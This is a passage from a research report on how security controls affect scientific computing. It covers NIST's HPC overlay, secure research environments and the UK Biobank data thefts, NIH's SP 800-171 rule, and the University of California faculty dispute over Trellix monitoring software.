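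Closed environments for sensitive data also slow some tasks more than others. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021) compares a protected virtual environment on the Cartesius supercomputer with the ordinary machine. Most tests ran at 92% to 98% of normal speed, but one set, which apparently measured writing to shared storage, ran at 55% to 65%.

### How NIST adapts standard controls

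Government security rules are mostly written for office computers, but NIST has published two documents that adapt them to supercomputers. The first, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Special Publication 800-223), is a guide to the threats and the usual defences. In it, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) write that users may consider security "valuable only to the extent that it does not significantly slow down" the system and impede research. They offer no survey to support this, but several of them work at centres that run such machines.

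The guide divides a supercomputer into four zones: an access zone where people log in, a management zone for administrators, a computing zone where jobs run, and a data storage zone. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, and it resembles an ordinary set of servers, so standard security tools work well there. Operators can use strict controls in the access zone and lighter ones where speed matters most.

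The second document, Special Publication 800-234, is an "overlay", which means a set of changes to an existing list of controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, published the draft. It starts from NIST's 287 controls for systems of moderate sensitivity and adds one on simultaneous sessions. These are some of the changes it suggests:

| Standard control | Adaptation in the 2025 draft |
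|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Scan running programs, but avoid repeated scans of huge shared storage. Scan data on users' own computers before they send it. |
| Logging | Remove duplicate records, and log most in the management zone and least in the storage and computing zones. |
| Encrypting internal traffic | Use private, isolated networks where encryption is impractical. |
| MFA | Require it on entry and when someone changes identity, but not for every connection between nodes. |
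| Logging out inactive users | Do not disconnect people whose jobs are running. Use screen locks, or tools that keep a program going after its user disconnects. |
| Allowing only approved software | Let users run their own programs where the work requires it, and isolate users from each other. |

The draft lets operators leave out the legal notice normally shown at each login inside the system, because users otherwise have to remove it from their job output. For large data flows, it suggests that security tools could inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. This would solve much of the firewall problem, but inspecting only a copy can't stop an attack as it passes through.

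NIST published the final version of the overlay in May 2026. According to the summary by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), it tailors 60 controls, the same number as the draft. In the draft, this left 228 of 288 controls, or 79%, without special guidance. That supports Adams and colleagues' argument that research computing is only partly a special case. However, the count gives a rule about visitors' badges the same weight as a rule about encryption, and several of the 60 controls affect researchers every day.

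The overlay records a consensus among experienced operators, and its draft contains no measurements of how much each control slows a machine. NIST now wants to reuse the work, and a July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), uses both documents as the starting point for securing the computers that train and run AI models. Guo and Tomlinson report that supercomputing centres received the overlay well, though Guo led the writing of it.

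### Which complaints hold up

The complaint that an ordinary firewall severely slows large, long-distance transfers has the strongest support, because the equation accounts for the slowdown and Penn State engineers fixed a real case of it. Researchers also had good reason to complain about the 2018 processor fixes. The general complaint that monitoring slows calculations looks much weaker, at least for well-designed tools.

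None of these studies tested commercial endpoint detection and response software on compute nodes. Such products may do more work than the research prototypes, so their overheads may not be as low. University of California faculty have complained that monitoring software slows their laptops, but tests on clusters cannot show whether it does.

There are also no good figures for the slowdown caused by encryption between nodes. Lincoln Laboratory's 2024 paper says that encrypted network tunnels have "significant overhead", and NIST's draft says that encrypting internal traffic may not yet be practical, but neither gives a number.

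A computing centre could answer many of these questions by running its users' own jobs, including ones that handle many small files, on identical nodes with and without the software. It would still have to find out how much slowdown scientists will accept, because the studies measured only machine timings, not whether researchers noticed the difference.

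## Secure research environments for sensitive data in use

Researchers who study medical records, tax data or companies' confidential files often work under much tighter limits than ordinary cluster users. They analyse the data in a secure research environment (also called a trusted research environment, enclave or safe haven), a closed computing space from which they cannot freely copy anything. The protected environment on the Cartesius supercomputer ran most tests at close to normal speed, so a closed system need not be slow. Users probably lose more time asking for permission to join, to bring in software and to take results out (egress).

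Scientists seem to put up with secure research environments mainly because they have no other way to get the data. Where they do have another way, their willingness to use the environment probably depends much more on its quality.

### A session from start to finish

The design that Arenas and colleagues published for the Alan Turing Institute illustrates what working in a secure research environment involves. Suppose a university team wants to study identifiable patient records from a hospital.

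The hospital and the university first sign a data sharing agreement and assess the risks to patients' privacy. An ethics committee may also have to approve the project. The project manager adds each researcher to the team, the hospital's representative approves each one, and everyone completes training in handling the data. The hospital then uploads the records with a one-time credential that lets it write to the storage but not read from it. Once the hospital reports that the transfer is complete, it loses access.

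A researcher works in an office that only known staff can enter, on a computer where the university controls what users can install. After a two-factor login, the computer shows a remote desktop, a live picture of a machine running elsewhere. The researcher can type and click as usual but cannot paste anything between the two machines, and nothing inside the environment can reach the internet. The records are read-only, but researchers can save modified copies in a scratch area, which the system regularly empties.

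The lack of internet access is a particular problem for programmers, who constantly download packages of other people's code. The environment has its own copy of the public package libraries for languages such as Python and R, but for data this sensitive it includes only approved packages. Researchers bring in their own code through an airlock. They get temporary permission to add files to a storage area that they cannot read. After this permission ends, the lead investigator and an independent referee review the files, which then become available inside the environment as read-only.

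Results go through a similar check before they leave the environment. The researcher puts the figures and tables in an output area, together with the script that produced them. The investigator, the hospital's representative and usually a referee decide whether the results are safe to release. They can approve some expected results in advance, such as simple averages, so that the hospital does not need to look at them again. When the project ends, staff delete its storage.

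A reviewer can check a table of averages fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether a neural network trained on patient records could reveal something about individual patients. Arenas and colleagues call this question "very subtle" and recommend expert review. In 2019 they knew of no guidelines for checking the output of complex machine learning methods.

Delays in egress add up because scientists rarely get a figure right the first time. If each review takes two working days and a team sends out results 12 times a year, it waits 24 working days a year. The team can continue other analysis while it waits, but collaborators outside the environment can't see the new results.

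### The five tiers

Few projects need all of these controls. Arenas and colleagues sort work into five tiers of sensitivity and recommend different controls for each:

| | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical material** | Tier 0: public data. Tier 1: unpublished data that could come out without harm. | Personal data with names replaced by codes, if re-identification is very unlikely; mildly confidential business data | Identifiable personal data; sensitive business data | Data whose release could seriously endanger people, or that foreign states might try to steal |
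| **Data coming in** | Ordinary transfer | High-security transfer | High-security transfer | High-security transfer |
| **Software coming in** | Straight from the internet | Full package libraries, up to six weeks old; the investigator approves anything else | Approved packages; the investigator and a referee approve anything else | As Tier 3 |
| **Egress** | Copying out allowed with the investigator's permission | Review of results; policy forbids copy-paste | Review of results; system blocks copy-paste | As Tier 3 |
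| **User access** | Project manager approves users, who can connect from anywhere | Project manager approves users, who connect through the institution's network | Data provider also approves users, who connect only from a restricted network | As Tier 3 |
| **Devices and rooms** | Any device, anywhere | Any device, anywhere | Managed device in a research office with controlled entry | Managed device locked to a desk in a secure room, with no phones |

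New data normally go into a Tier 3 environment first, even if the provider thinks they are harmless, so that the investigator can look at them before anyone chooses a lower tier.

Arenas and colleagues regard the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 as the most important for both risk and productivity. At Tier 2 they worry mostly about breaches caused by researchers working around the controls, and about data that people wrongly believe to be anonymous. At Tier 3 they also plan for criminals, activists and competent hackers. At Tier 4 the attackers may be states or organised crime groups, and an attacker may have joined the research team.

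For researchers, the main changes at Tier 3 are where they can work and which machine they can use. At Tier 2 they can work from home on their own laptop through a VPN, but at Tier 3 they must use a managed computer in a particular office. Arenas and colleagues say control of researchers' devices is perhaps one of the most controversial questions for research organisations, and that scientists defend their machines "with reasonable jealousy". They suggest letting researchers choose a device they fully control, as long as it cannot connect to Tier 3 or 4. If the institution can afford it, a researcher might have a managed desktop for sensitive work and a laptop they control for everything else.

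The recommendation for Tier 2 was to forbid copy-paste by policy without blocking it, but the Alan Turing Institute's own system blocked it. A policy is less annoying for someone who wants to paste an error message into a search engine, while a technical block also stops people who forget or ignore the policy.

### Why the Turing classifies phases of work

The tier applies to a "work package", not to a dataset. A work package is one phase of a project, including its datasets, planned analysis, tools and expected results. The same dataset can therefore be in different tiers in different projects.

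Arenas and colleagues chose this approach because the sensitivity of data depends on how people use it. Two datasets that are each anonymous may identify people when combined. Public social media posts are harmless enough by themselves, but an analysis that uses them to guess who has an undiagnosed neurological condition produces highly sensitive information.

Classifying each phase of a project can also make researchers' work easier. A team might replace patients' names with codes in a Tier 3 environment, then move the coded data to Tier 2 for months of analysis. If the original dataset determined the tier for the whole project, the team would have to do all its work in the restricted office.

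The investigator and the data provider classify each work package separately, using the same flowchart. If the work is likely to be Tier 2 or above, a referee also classifies it. Arenas and colleagues want a referee because the investigator and provider have different incentives. The provider loses little from over-classification and may blame the research team when results arrive late, while the researchers bear less of the risk if the tier is too low. The cost-benefit account predicts this mismatch. The referees would be unpaid colleagues, as in journal peer review, and Arenas and colleagues admit that this arrangement may be hard to set up.

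If the parties proceed without agreeing, the highest tier that any of them proposed applies. This protects the data, but it also lets one very cautious person impose Tier 3 on everyone. Teams must also repeat the classification whenever they add a dataset or change the purpose of the analysis. Exploratory research changes direction often, so this could become a serious burden. Arenas and colleagues made recommendations but did not measure how long classification takes.

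Each work package gets its own environment, so one project's strict rules do not affect another project. Building each environment by hand would take too long, so engineers describe the machines, storage, network and access rules in code, and a cloud service creates them automatically. Auditors can read the code to check the rules. A badly built website for managing the environments could give an intruder access to all of them. Microsoft gave the Alan Turing Institute $5 million worth of cloud time, some of it for this work, but the design does not depend on a public cloud.

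### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data from over 500,000 volunteers, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. Its recent history shows what can happen when a closed environment does not check what data leaves it.

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download participants' data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. Researchers signed an agreement to delete the data when their project ended. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform in 2020 and made it the default in mid-2024, so most researchers could no longer download participants' records. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained records.

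In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) linked three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had got in through a registered colleague's account, and in another a temporary employee had done the same. UK Biobank believes that the people involved in all three cases altered tables of participants' data and exported them from the platform, and that nobody bought the data. Its oversight committee acknowledges that there was limited opportunity to verify the facts independently.

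The registered researchers may have lent out their accounts to save time, as employees at the energy company did with their passwords. If so, a well-meaning workaround made the theft possible, even though selling the data was not well-meaning.

Researchers have also shared some UK Biobank data by accident. In response, UK Biobank introduced mandatory training and daily automated searches for data in the wrong place. It also suspended access for a major US university after one researcher there did not take enough care.

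After the thefts, UK Biobank closed the whole platform and said it would not reopen until it could check outputs. It expected to start with manual checks, which it called very resource intensive at its scale, and to introduce an automated system in early 2027. In its tender for that system, UK Biobank states that trusted research environments have so far relied on staff to review each request.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists conditions for reopening the platform in addition to checking outputs. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the government bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and researchers and their institutions had to comply fully with UK Biobank's rules.

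In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced that access would return in phases from September. Researchers replied by asking when. On 14 September, one asked whether they could at least continue their analysis on the platform, even if they could not download the results. By then the platform had been closed for at least four and a half months, almost three times as long as the ransomware attack stopped observations at ALMA. UK Biobank's *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers".

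The closure had lasted about as many working days as four years of the egress waits in the earlier example, and researchers could not do other analysis on the platform during it. Reviewing every export would therefore have been much less disruptive, provided the reviews were reasonably quick and prevented the thefts.

UK Biobank is too optimistic in saying that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once it checks outputs. Arenas and colleagues concede that no remote desktop can completely prevent a script from capturing the screen. A script that displayed ten columns of data for 50 participants at a time and saved one image a second would copy those columns for 500,000 people in under three hours. At the same rate, with 5,000 letters per image, copying a single genome of three billion letters would take about a week. An output check combined with a remote desktop therefore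 protects very large files much better than small tables.

Strict checks on what leaves a secure research environment can give researchers access to more data. In 2025, UK Biobank, the government and the health service agreed that records from family doctors would not go on the UK Biobank platform until output checks were in place. Researchers who need those records have a good reason to want the checks.

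### Review times at Purdue

In the United States, universities often build secure environments for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that they must protect under set rules. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists the controls for protecting CUI on non-government systems, and some defence contracts also require certification.

Yang, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Controlled Unclassified Information in Research Institutions*, describe how Purdue University in Indiana organised this work. From 2018 Purdue used a single process to take projects from contract to computing system. An internal annual check gave these results:

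| Type of review | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews under medical, financial and student privacy laws | All within eight weeks |
| Technology control plans, which limit access to restricted technology | All within five business days |
| Security reviews | All within 30 days |
| Security exceptions | 78% current, up from 76% in 2020 |

These figures are upper limits, not typical waits. A review that took the full eight weeks would take up about 5% of a three-year grant period, a noticeable delay, especially if a student could not start work until it was over.

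A security exception is usually formal permission to depart from a control for a limited time, after which someone has to renew it, though Yang and colleagues do not define the term. If Purdue used it that way, 22% of its exceptions had lapsed or were overdue for review. The departures were at least on record, unlike a dataset quietly copied to a laptop, but the university was not keeping up with them, and the rate had hardly improved in a year. Yang and colleagues do not say how many exceptions there were or which controls they concerned.

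Yang and colleagues also timed the approval of federal contracts over four years. Contracts took 22.28 days on average without an export control review and 39.24 days with one, a difference of about 17 days. About 75% of all federal contracts were finished within 30 days. Yang and colleagues say that the process made approval faster, and that an export control review typically adds 30 to 90 days. This may be a real improvement, but they give no figures from before 2018 for comparison. The times also cover only the signing of contracts, so they exclude any wait for an account or for results to leave a secure system.

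A survey of about 189 researchers, students and IT administrators suggests that confusion about controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a bigger problem than opposition. Only 7.4% were confident in their knowledge of CUI, about 61% said they knew nothing about it, and 46% were not sure whether their own research involved it. This confusion is not surprising, since the government had 125 categories of CUI in 2020. By contrast, almost 88% understood the basics of the student privacy law, probably because most had to take training in it.

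### The NIH requirement

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs databases of human genetic information that only approved researchers can use. In July 2024 it announced that from 25 January 2025 these researchers would have to declare that their institution's systems met NIST SP 800-171. According to the University of Michigan's *ATTENTION* notice, the rule covers 20 data repositories and applies even if NIH does not fund the research. Researchers with existing agreements had to comply when they renewed them.

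Universities mostly complained about time and money. COGR, an association of research universities, asked NIH to postpone the date. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) records that NIH refused, but agreed to accept institutions that had done their best and had a written plan for the remaining gaps. This concession was important because NIH had given six months' notice, and CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of academic computing centres, estimates that a new system on campus takes at least a year to build.

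The same guide cites a COGR survey on the cost of compliance. Universities with research spending below $100 million a year had spent $12,500 on IT and $7,400 on preparation and training. Larger ones had spent about $147,000 on IT and $65,555 on preparation and training. These figures exclude new supercomputing hardware and software. More than half of CASC's members chose to adapt systems they had already built for medical privacy law, so researchers who used those systems may have noticed little change.

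In October 2025, nine months after NIH's security rule took effect, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told researchers that the institution had paused access to NIH's controlled data. More than 25 internal teams were working through 110 controls and hoped to finish by January 2026.

Wake Forest stopped work even though NIH accepted plans for unmet controls. It did not explain why a plan was not enough, but institutions have reason to be careful about what they sign. Both the institution and the researcher have to vouch for the system, according to WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025). The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) reports NIH's warning that misleading statements could lead to action against both.

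Some researchers found the rule stricter than their data seemed to need. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who wanted brain scans and questionnaires from a large study of adolescents. Lynn did not plan to use genetic data, but according to the study's website, anyone who wanted any of its data would soon need a compliant server. Lynn's group lost access for two months before it found a limited, temporary workaround, and its research has slowed. This is what Arenas and colleagues mean by over-classification. Under the Turing's scheme, Lynn's project could have gone into a lower tier than a genetic study using the same source.

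In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on which kinds of human data should be under controlled access (NIH, 2025). FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected that the policy treated every listed kind of data the same way, including height and weight, regardless of the risk to privacy. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy*, brain imaging researchers also opposed it because it would let them share some scans only through controlled repositories.

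CASC (2026) supported the aim of protecting participants but gave examples of controls that would not work. One rule requires staff to escort visitors wherever the protected data are, but a hospital that collects research data on its wards could not realistically escort every patient and relative. CASC asked NIH to specify which protections it wanted at each stage of a project, much as the Turing does with its work packages.

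These organisations said the rules applied too widely and might be impractical, but they did not object to protecting patients. Organisations that want NIH to listen have a reason to frame their objections this way, and individual scientists may be less diplomatic.

### What researchers want from an environment

People who program for a living care a great deal about the tools inside an environment. Arenas and colleagues recommend R, Python, common text editors, and an internal service for tracking changes to code. They also recommend making new packages available with only a short delay, since researchers like to use the latest methods and a long delay holds back security fixes. An environment with only a spreadsheet and an outdated statistics program would give these users a strong reason to work elsewhere.

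Limited computing power is a common complaint in the United States. CASC's members report growing demand from researchers who want to analyse controlled data on supercomputers. But NIST SP 800-171 was written with office systems in mind, and centres have struggled to apply it to large clusters. CASC wants NIH to let centres use NIST's supercomputing overlay as a guide. Commercial clouds offer compliant machines quickly, but CASC cites studies that put them at three to eight times the cost of running a system on campus, and laboratories used to free campus clusters will be reluctant to pay.

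Secure environments are sometimes so isolated that researchers cannot transfer the data into them. CASC says that NIH repositories' download instructions do not account for isolated systems and that many are out of date. It warns that researchers could respond by trying to download the data outside a secure environment. Seventy-five members of a group for staff who support regulated research have asked NIH to consider Globus, a file transfer service that many universities already use.

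Moving data out of a secure environment (egress) is easier when everyone knows what is allowed. CASC's members are frustrated because they cannot tell how much researchers must summarise data before sharing it, and they asked for examples and template tables. A clear rule would also let researchers move heavy calculations on summarised data to a faster, less restricted machine.

Another approach is to send the analysis to the institution that holds the data, so that the data never leave. DataSHIELD, an open-source program that Arenas and colleagues mention, works this way. The approach suits standard statistics better than work that requires looking at individual records to find out what went wrong.

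Researchers probably use these environments mainly because they have no other way to get the data. UK Biobank kept ordinary downloads available for most kinds of data until 2024, four years after it opened its platform. Its committee now wants incentives to move every project onto the platform, so some projects evidently still rely on downloaded copies. UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* shows that researchers could ask not to use the platform until May 2026, when UK Biobank stopped taking requests.

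High use of a compulsory environment is therefore weak evidence of its quality. Usage records also leave out researchers who gave up or chose a different subject before applying for access.

Data that researchers collect themselves are a better test of whether they accept secure environments. A political scientist who has recorded interviews with migrants already has the files on a laptop, so no repository can withhold them. The university can order the scientist to move the files to its secure environment, but it may never find out whether the scientist did. Good software, enough computing power and quick reviews are likely to matter most in cases like this.

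## The University of California dispute over monitoring software

In 2024 the University of California (UC) ordered its ten campuses to install software that monitors researchers' laptops. Faculty organised against the software, and in June 2025 their representatives voted to demand that UC stop using it. UC refused. It is now replacing the product with a similar one, but it began looking for a replacement before the vote. Letters, petitions and minutes record the dispute in unusual detail, although they contain little from people who installed the software without comment.

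### The order and the reasons for it

On 26 February 2024 UC's president, Michael Drake, wrote to the chancellors who run the campuses. *Request for a freeze on the rollout of the new cybersecurity software* (Barish, 2025), a later protest from faculty leaders at the Riverside campus, includes a copy of the letter. By 28 May 2025, each campus had to:

- train every employee in security
- identify and track every device on university networks, and manage its vulnerabilities
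- use multi-factor authentication (MFA) on all campus and health email
- run software on health email that stops sensitive data from leaving
- install approved endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on every machine covered by UC's deployment standards

A campus that missed any of these goals would pay 15% more for its cyber insurance. A unit that had not complied could owe up to $500,000 towards the cost of any resulting security incident, and its head would need the chancellor's approval for a merit pay rise.

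Drake did not name a product, but UCLA, the Los Angeles campus, told its staff that Trellix was the only EDR software UC had approved. The deployment standards determined which machines needed it. According to the UC Academic Senate's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, UC did not publish them, so professors could not look up whether the order covered a laptop they had bought themselves. (The Academic Senate is the body through which UC's faculty take part in running the university.)

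UC had serious reasons for the order. Its current security programme began in 2015 after a large data breach at UCLA, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 10 October. Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, said that attacks had increased significantly since then. UC had lost personal data, health information and faculty research that nobody could recover. Insurers now required EDR and credit agencies expected it, Williams said in the UC Academic Senate's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) for 12 June.

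UC first used Trellix to watch network traffic, but UCLA also points out that more and more of that traffic is encrypted and that laptops often leave campus. Software on the laptop can detect an attack in both situations. This is a good argument for some kind of protection on each machine, but how much the software should record and who should see those records are separate questions.

### What Trellix can see and do

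EDR software needs very broad access to a computer because it has to watch all the other programs. At UCLA, Trellix logs events such as programs starting, files changing, network connections and web addresses. The log usually stays on the computer for one to six days.

If Trellix detects a threat, it sends part of the log to a UCLA-owned server. It may add a snapshot of activity from the ten minutes before and after the event. UCLA keeps these records for a year, and analysts at Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, also receive them.

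UCLA's security staff can then retrieve the rest of the log. They can also copy an individual file, but only with the owner's consent or with authorisation under a campus policy. In a serious case, they can disconnect the computer from the network to stop an intruder from using it to reach other machines. Once the software is in blocking mode, generally only the security team can remove it.

UC San Diego's *Secure Connect* page distinguishes what Trellix can do from what the campus allows. The software can list every file on a machine, copy its memory during an attack, and search many machines for signs of a known threat. San Diego says it uses these functions only as UC's Electronic Communications Policy permits. In the previous five years, it had not needed a full copy of anyone's machine for an investigation.

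The official explanations did not always agree. San Diego's page says in one place that Trellix supports copying a full disk, and in another that administrators cannot download a disk's full contents. UCLA says that Trellix does not automatically collect browsing history, whereas San Diego says that it automatically collects recently visited web addresses when there is an alert. Different settings or careless wording might explain these discrepancies, but a professor who compared the pages would have some reason to doubt the assurances.

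Campuses also had different rules for personal devices. UCLA required Trellix on any personal computer used for university work, and admitted that this "does reduce your personal privacy". At San Diego, faculty and staff who wanted to reach protected systems from a personal computer had to install Microsoft's device management software or get an exception. In *Upcoming Antivirus/EDR Change*, one IT unit at Davis announced a security software requirement for university-owned devices only.

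UCLA attributed its rule on personal devices to the UC president's office, but that office's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Overview* describes EDR as software for devices that UC owns.

### What faculty objected to

The most prominent complaint was about privacy, especially that the federal government could obtain faculty data. Trellix belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and a federal agency share information about threats. *Concerns Regarding UCOP Cybersecurity Mandate* (2025), from a council of UC faculty associations (CUCFA), argued that government agencies would therefore probably be able to see the data without a warrant. UC San Diego replied that Trellix does not share data voluntarily and requires a written legal request.

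The faculty groups cited no case of Trellix passing a professor's files to the government through the collaborative. The title of a blog post by drkev, *UC Gives Trump Administration Access to All Faculty Computers*, went well beyond the evidence.

Court orders and official investigations are a more realistic concern. In 2025 a federal civil rights office rejected the redacted complaint summaries Berkeley had sent and required fuller records with personal details, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) for 9 October. UC released names. These were complaint records rather than EDR data, but the case shows that the government can obtain information a university already holds, and keeping security logs for a year increases the amount it could request.

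Opponents also objected to the software's control over the machine. Kevork Abazajian, the professor who led the proposal for the June vote, said it could monitor, extract, alter or delete files without the owner's consent or knowledge. San Diego acknowledges that Trellix can delete files remotely, but says staff must review each deletion first. That assurance covers the university's own actions, so it is less helpful if someone breaks into the supplier, as happened to Trellix's predecessor, FireEye, in 2020.

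Researchers who study people also worried that IT staff might gain access to confidential data about participants without the ethics committee's approval, a risk Barish pointed out. UC San Diego says Trellix has no access to research content, and it lets researchers with special requirements ask for isolated or exempt systems. But Trellix records file names, and a file named after an interviewee could reveal that the person took part in a study.

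Faculty also complained that the software slowed their computers. The Senate's computing committee wrote in 2024 that many faculty had performance problems after installing it, and one Riverside professor reported losing control of a mouse and keyboard. UCLA says that Trellix uses few resources, but advises administrators to test it on their own systems. Neither the faculty nor UCLA gave timings to support their claims.

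Cost mattered most to people without a UC-supplied computer. Some Riverside faculty bought a second computer with their own money to separate university work from private life, and others could not afford one. In *UC faculty concerned over lack of consultation, privacy on cybersecurity software* (Saklawi, 2025), a lecturers' union representative says UC should either exempt lecturers or buy them all computers. Supplying laptops would resolve this complaint and much of the privacy complaint, because private files could stay on a machine without the software.

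The computing committee also doubted that EDR would work. It had seen no data on effectiveness, and it argued that some of UC's worst breaches came through suppliers' software or through people tricked into giving up information. That argument is only partly convincing, because EDR can detect what intruders do after they get in, even if they used a stolen password. IT staff later showed the committee the causes of UC's 78 most serious incidents of 2024, along with information about incidents that EDR had prevented or would have prevented. The Senate's annual report does not include the figures, and says there was still interest in evidence that the controls worked.

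The committee had also initially questioned the effectiveness of MFA and security training. A year later, Riverside's faculty leaders called both "reasonable and relatively uncontroversial". They objected to software that ran permanently on personal computers, and suggested running it only when someone connected to university systems. This would keep much of people's private activity out of the logs, but an attacker could infect a laptop while the software was off, and that laptop might then connect to the university.

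### How the opposition grew

Many of the objections were also about who had made the decision. The computing committee learned of Drake's order weeks after he sent it, through rumours from IT staff. On 15 May 2024 it complained that UC had not respected shared governance. Steintrager, who chaired the Academic Senate, sent its concerns to Drake on 6 June and asked for meaningful consultation.

Drake (2025) replied nine months later, on 7 March, less than 12 weeks before the deadline. Drake promised full consultation and made one clear concession. The threat to the pay of "unit heads" would now apply only to deans, vice chancellors and people of similar rank. UC's security policy defined the term so loosely that the original threat might have applied to any professor with an outside grant.

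Most faculty had still not heard of the order in December 2024, according to the Senate's annual report. A special meeting of the Assembly, the Senate's representative body, drew attention to it in February 2025. In March more than 200 faculty signed a letter asking UC to postpone the software. On 5 May UCLA gave employees until 1 June to install Trellix if they wanted to keep using certain important applications, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Faculty have significant concerns about Trellix* (2025).

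Some opponents began by asking for more time. In CUCFA's *Delay the UC cybersecurity mandate* (2025), the faculty associations acknowledged on 8 May that UC urgently needed to secure its data. By June their demands had grown. According to CUCFA's *Pause Trellix and Form a Working Group to Explore Cybersecurity Solutions* (2025), over 1,000 people signed a petition against EDR of any kind. CUCFA also asked that future changes to security policy require a majority vote of UC's tenured and tenure-track faculty. Requiring such a vote would make it hard to respond quickly to a new kind of attack.

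A petition put a resolution against Trellix on the Assembly's agenda for 12 June (UCLA Faculty Association, 2025). The debate was less one-sided than the result suggests. Abazajian argued that faculty had worked securely without Trellix and that a short gap would add little risk. Abazajian also suggested less intrusive methods such as remote browser isolation, which opens web pages on a separate machine. Browser isolation protects against malicious websites but would do much less against an infected USB drive.

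When a member asked why individuals could not opt out, Williams answered that one compromised machine could endanger shared networks, much as stolen accounts did in the university break-ins described earlier.

A cybersecurity expert who had chaired the computing committee wanted to keep Trellix but add safeguards, including technical limits on surveillance, a record of everything administrators did with the software, faculty access to that record, and public reports. UCLA already had such a record, but only auditors, campus leaders and bodies they chose could inspect it. Letting faculty representatives see it would have addressed part of the privacy complaint without removing the software.

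The Assembly passed the *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software* (Cheung, 2025) by 27 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. It demanded that UC immediately suspend Trellix and similarly invasive software on faculty and researchers' computers, and that faculty representatives take part in evaluating any future monitoring software. Supporters made up 82% of those who voted for or against, but 57% of all 47 members who took part. Some members had supported faculty oversight but opposed an immediate suspension, which may explain some of the abstentions.

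### UC's refusal

Williams (2025) rejected the demand on Drake's behalf on 11 July. Williams wrote that attacks were becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and that Drake remained committed to carrying out the whole security plan. Over 600 colleges and universities used Trellix EDR. UC staff and suppliers had to follow the Electronic Communications Policy. Williams also promised to keep meeting the computing committee every month.

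The figure of 600 colleges suggests that UC's choice was not unusual, but it does not show that the software prevented attacks at those colleges or that their faculty accepted it. Williams also wrote that Trellix does not monitor the content of academic work, personal communications or browser history "for purposes unrelated to cybersecurity threats". Critics could fairly reply that this wording still permits examining all three during a security investigation.

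UC could refuse because the Senate's role in such decisions is advisory. James Milliken, who became president in August, told the Assembly in October that he was reviewing the issue. By December he had paused UC-wide messages about EDR, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 12 December. The pause did not apply to the software itself.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) wrote to Williams on 23 October. AAUP (2025) argued that the software threatened academic freedom and that faculty should help make and approve policies of this kind. The association wanted UC to stop installing Trellix and any other EDR product, such as CrowdStrike.

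### Why UC is moving to CrowdStrike

UC signed an agreement with CrowdStrike nine months later, on 18 July 2026. UCLA will retire Trellix by 31 May 2027, according to its *Trellix Endpoint Security (HX) Antivirus* page. Someone who knew only of the resolution and the replacement might conclude that the faculty had won.

The records do not support this. The UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 25 April show that UC was already inviting bids from suppliers seven weeks before the vote, because the Trellix licence was going to expire. Apart from cost, the main criteria were technical requirements and data privacy.

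UC's stated reasons for choosing CrowdStrike are price and better threat protection. UC Systemwide Procurement's *CrowdStrike* (2026) page advertises a 61% reduction from "initial pricing" but does not specify whether this means CrowdStrike's first offer or some other price. UCLA (2026) told its campus in July that the new product would detect and stop more threats.

CrowdStrike's software is the same kind of tool as Trellix. According to the University of Michigan's *Endpoint Protection* page, CrowdStrike records who logs in, which programs run and the names of files that are read or written. UC San Diego describes Trellix in almost the same words. Barish had cited the disruption that CrowdStrike caused at many organisations in July 2024 as a reason to worry about this kind of software.

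Faculty had some say in the choice. Williams told the Assembly in June 2025 that a working group with faculty representatives was already evaluating alternatives. But the procurement page lists a negotiating team from purchasing, security, risk, privacy and legal offices, and mentions no faculty role. The computing committee's chair was still pressing for more consultation on the contract in February 2026, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

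The pressure may have had more influence on the terms. By April 2026 UC had negotiated assurances about privacy, and CrowdStrike's system could be divided into three tiers, which might let campuses treat some users differently. Every campus also had a way to request an exemption from EDR, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 24 April. In early 2025, some campus security teams had said there could be no exceptions. But UC also had ordinary legal reasons to want privacy terms, and none of these documents attributes the terms to the resolution.

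### How many people installed it

There are few installation figures, and most of them also cover other controls. The UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 28 February give the figures for Merced, and UC Davis' *Cybersecurity Mandate Update* (2025) gives those for an administrative division at Davis.

| Place | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merced | October 2024 to February 2025 | Rose from 88% to 99% | Compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
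| Berkeley | April 2025 | About 70% | EDR deployment |
| One administrative division at Davis | May 2025 | All of about 1,700 workstations and 300 servers | Trellix installation |
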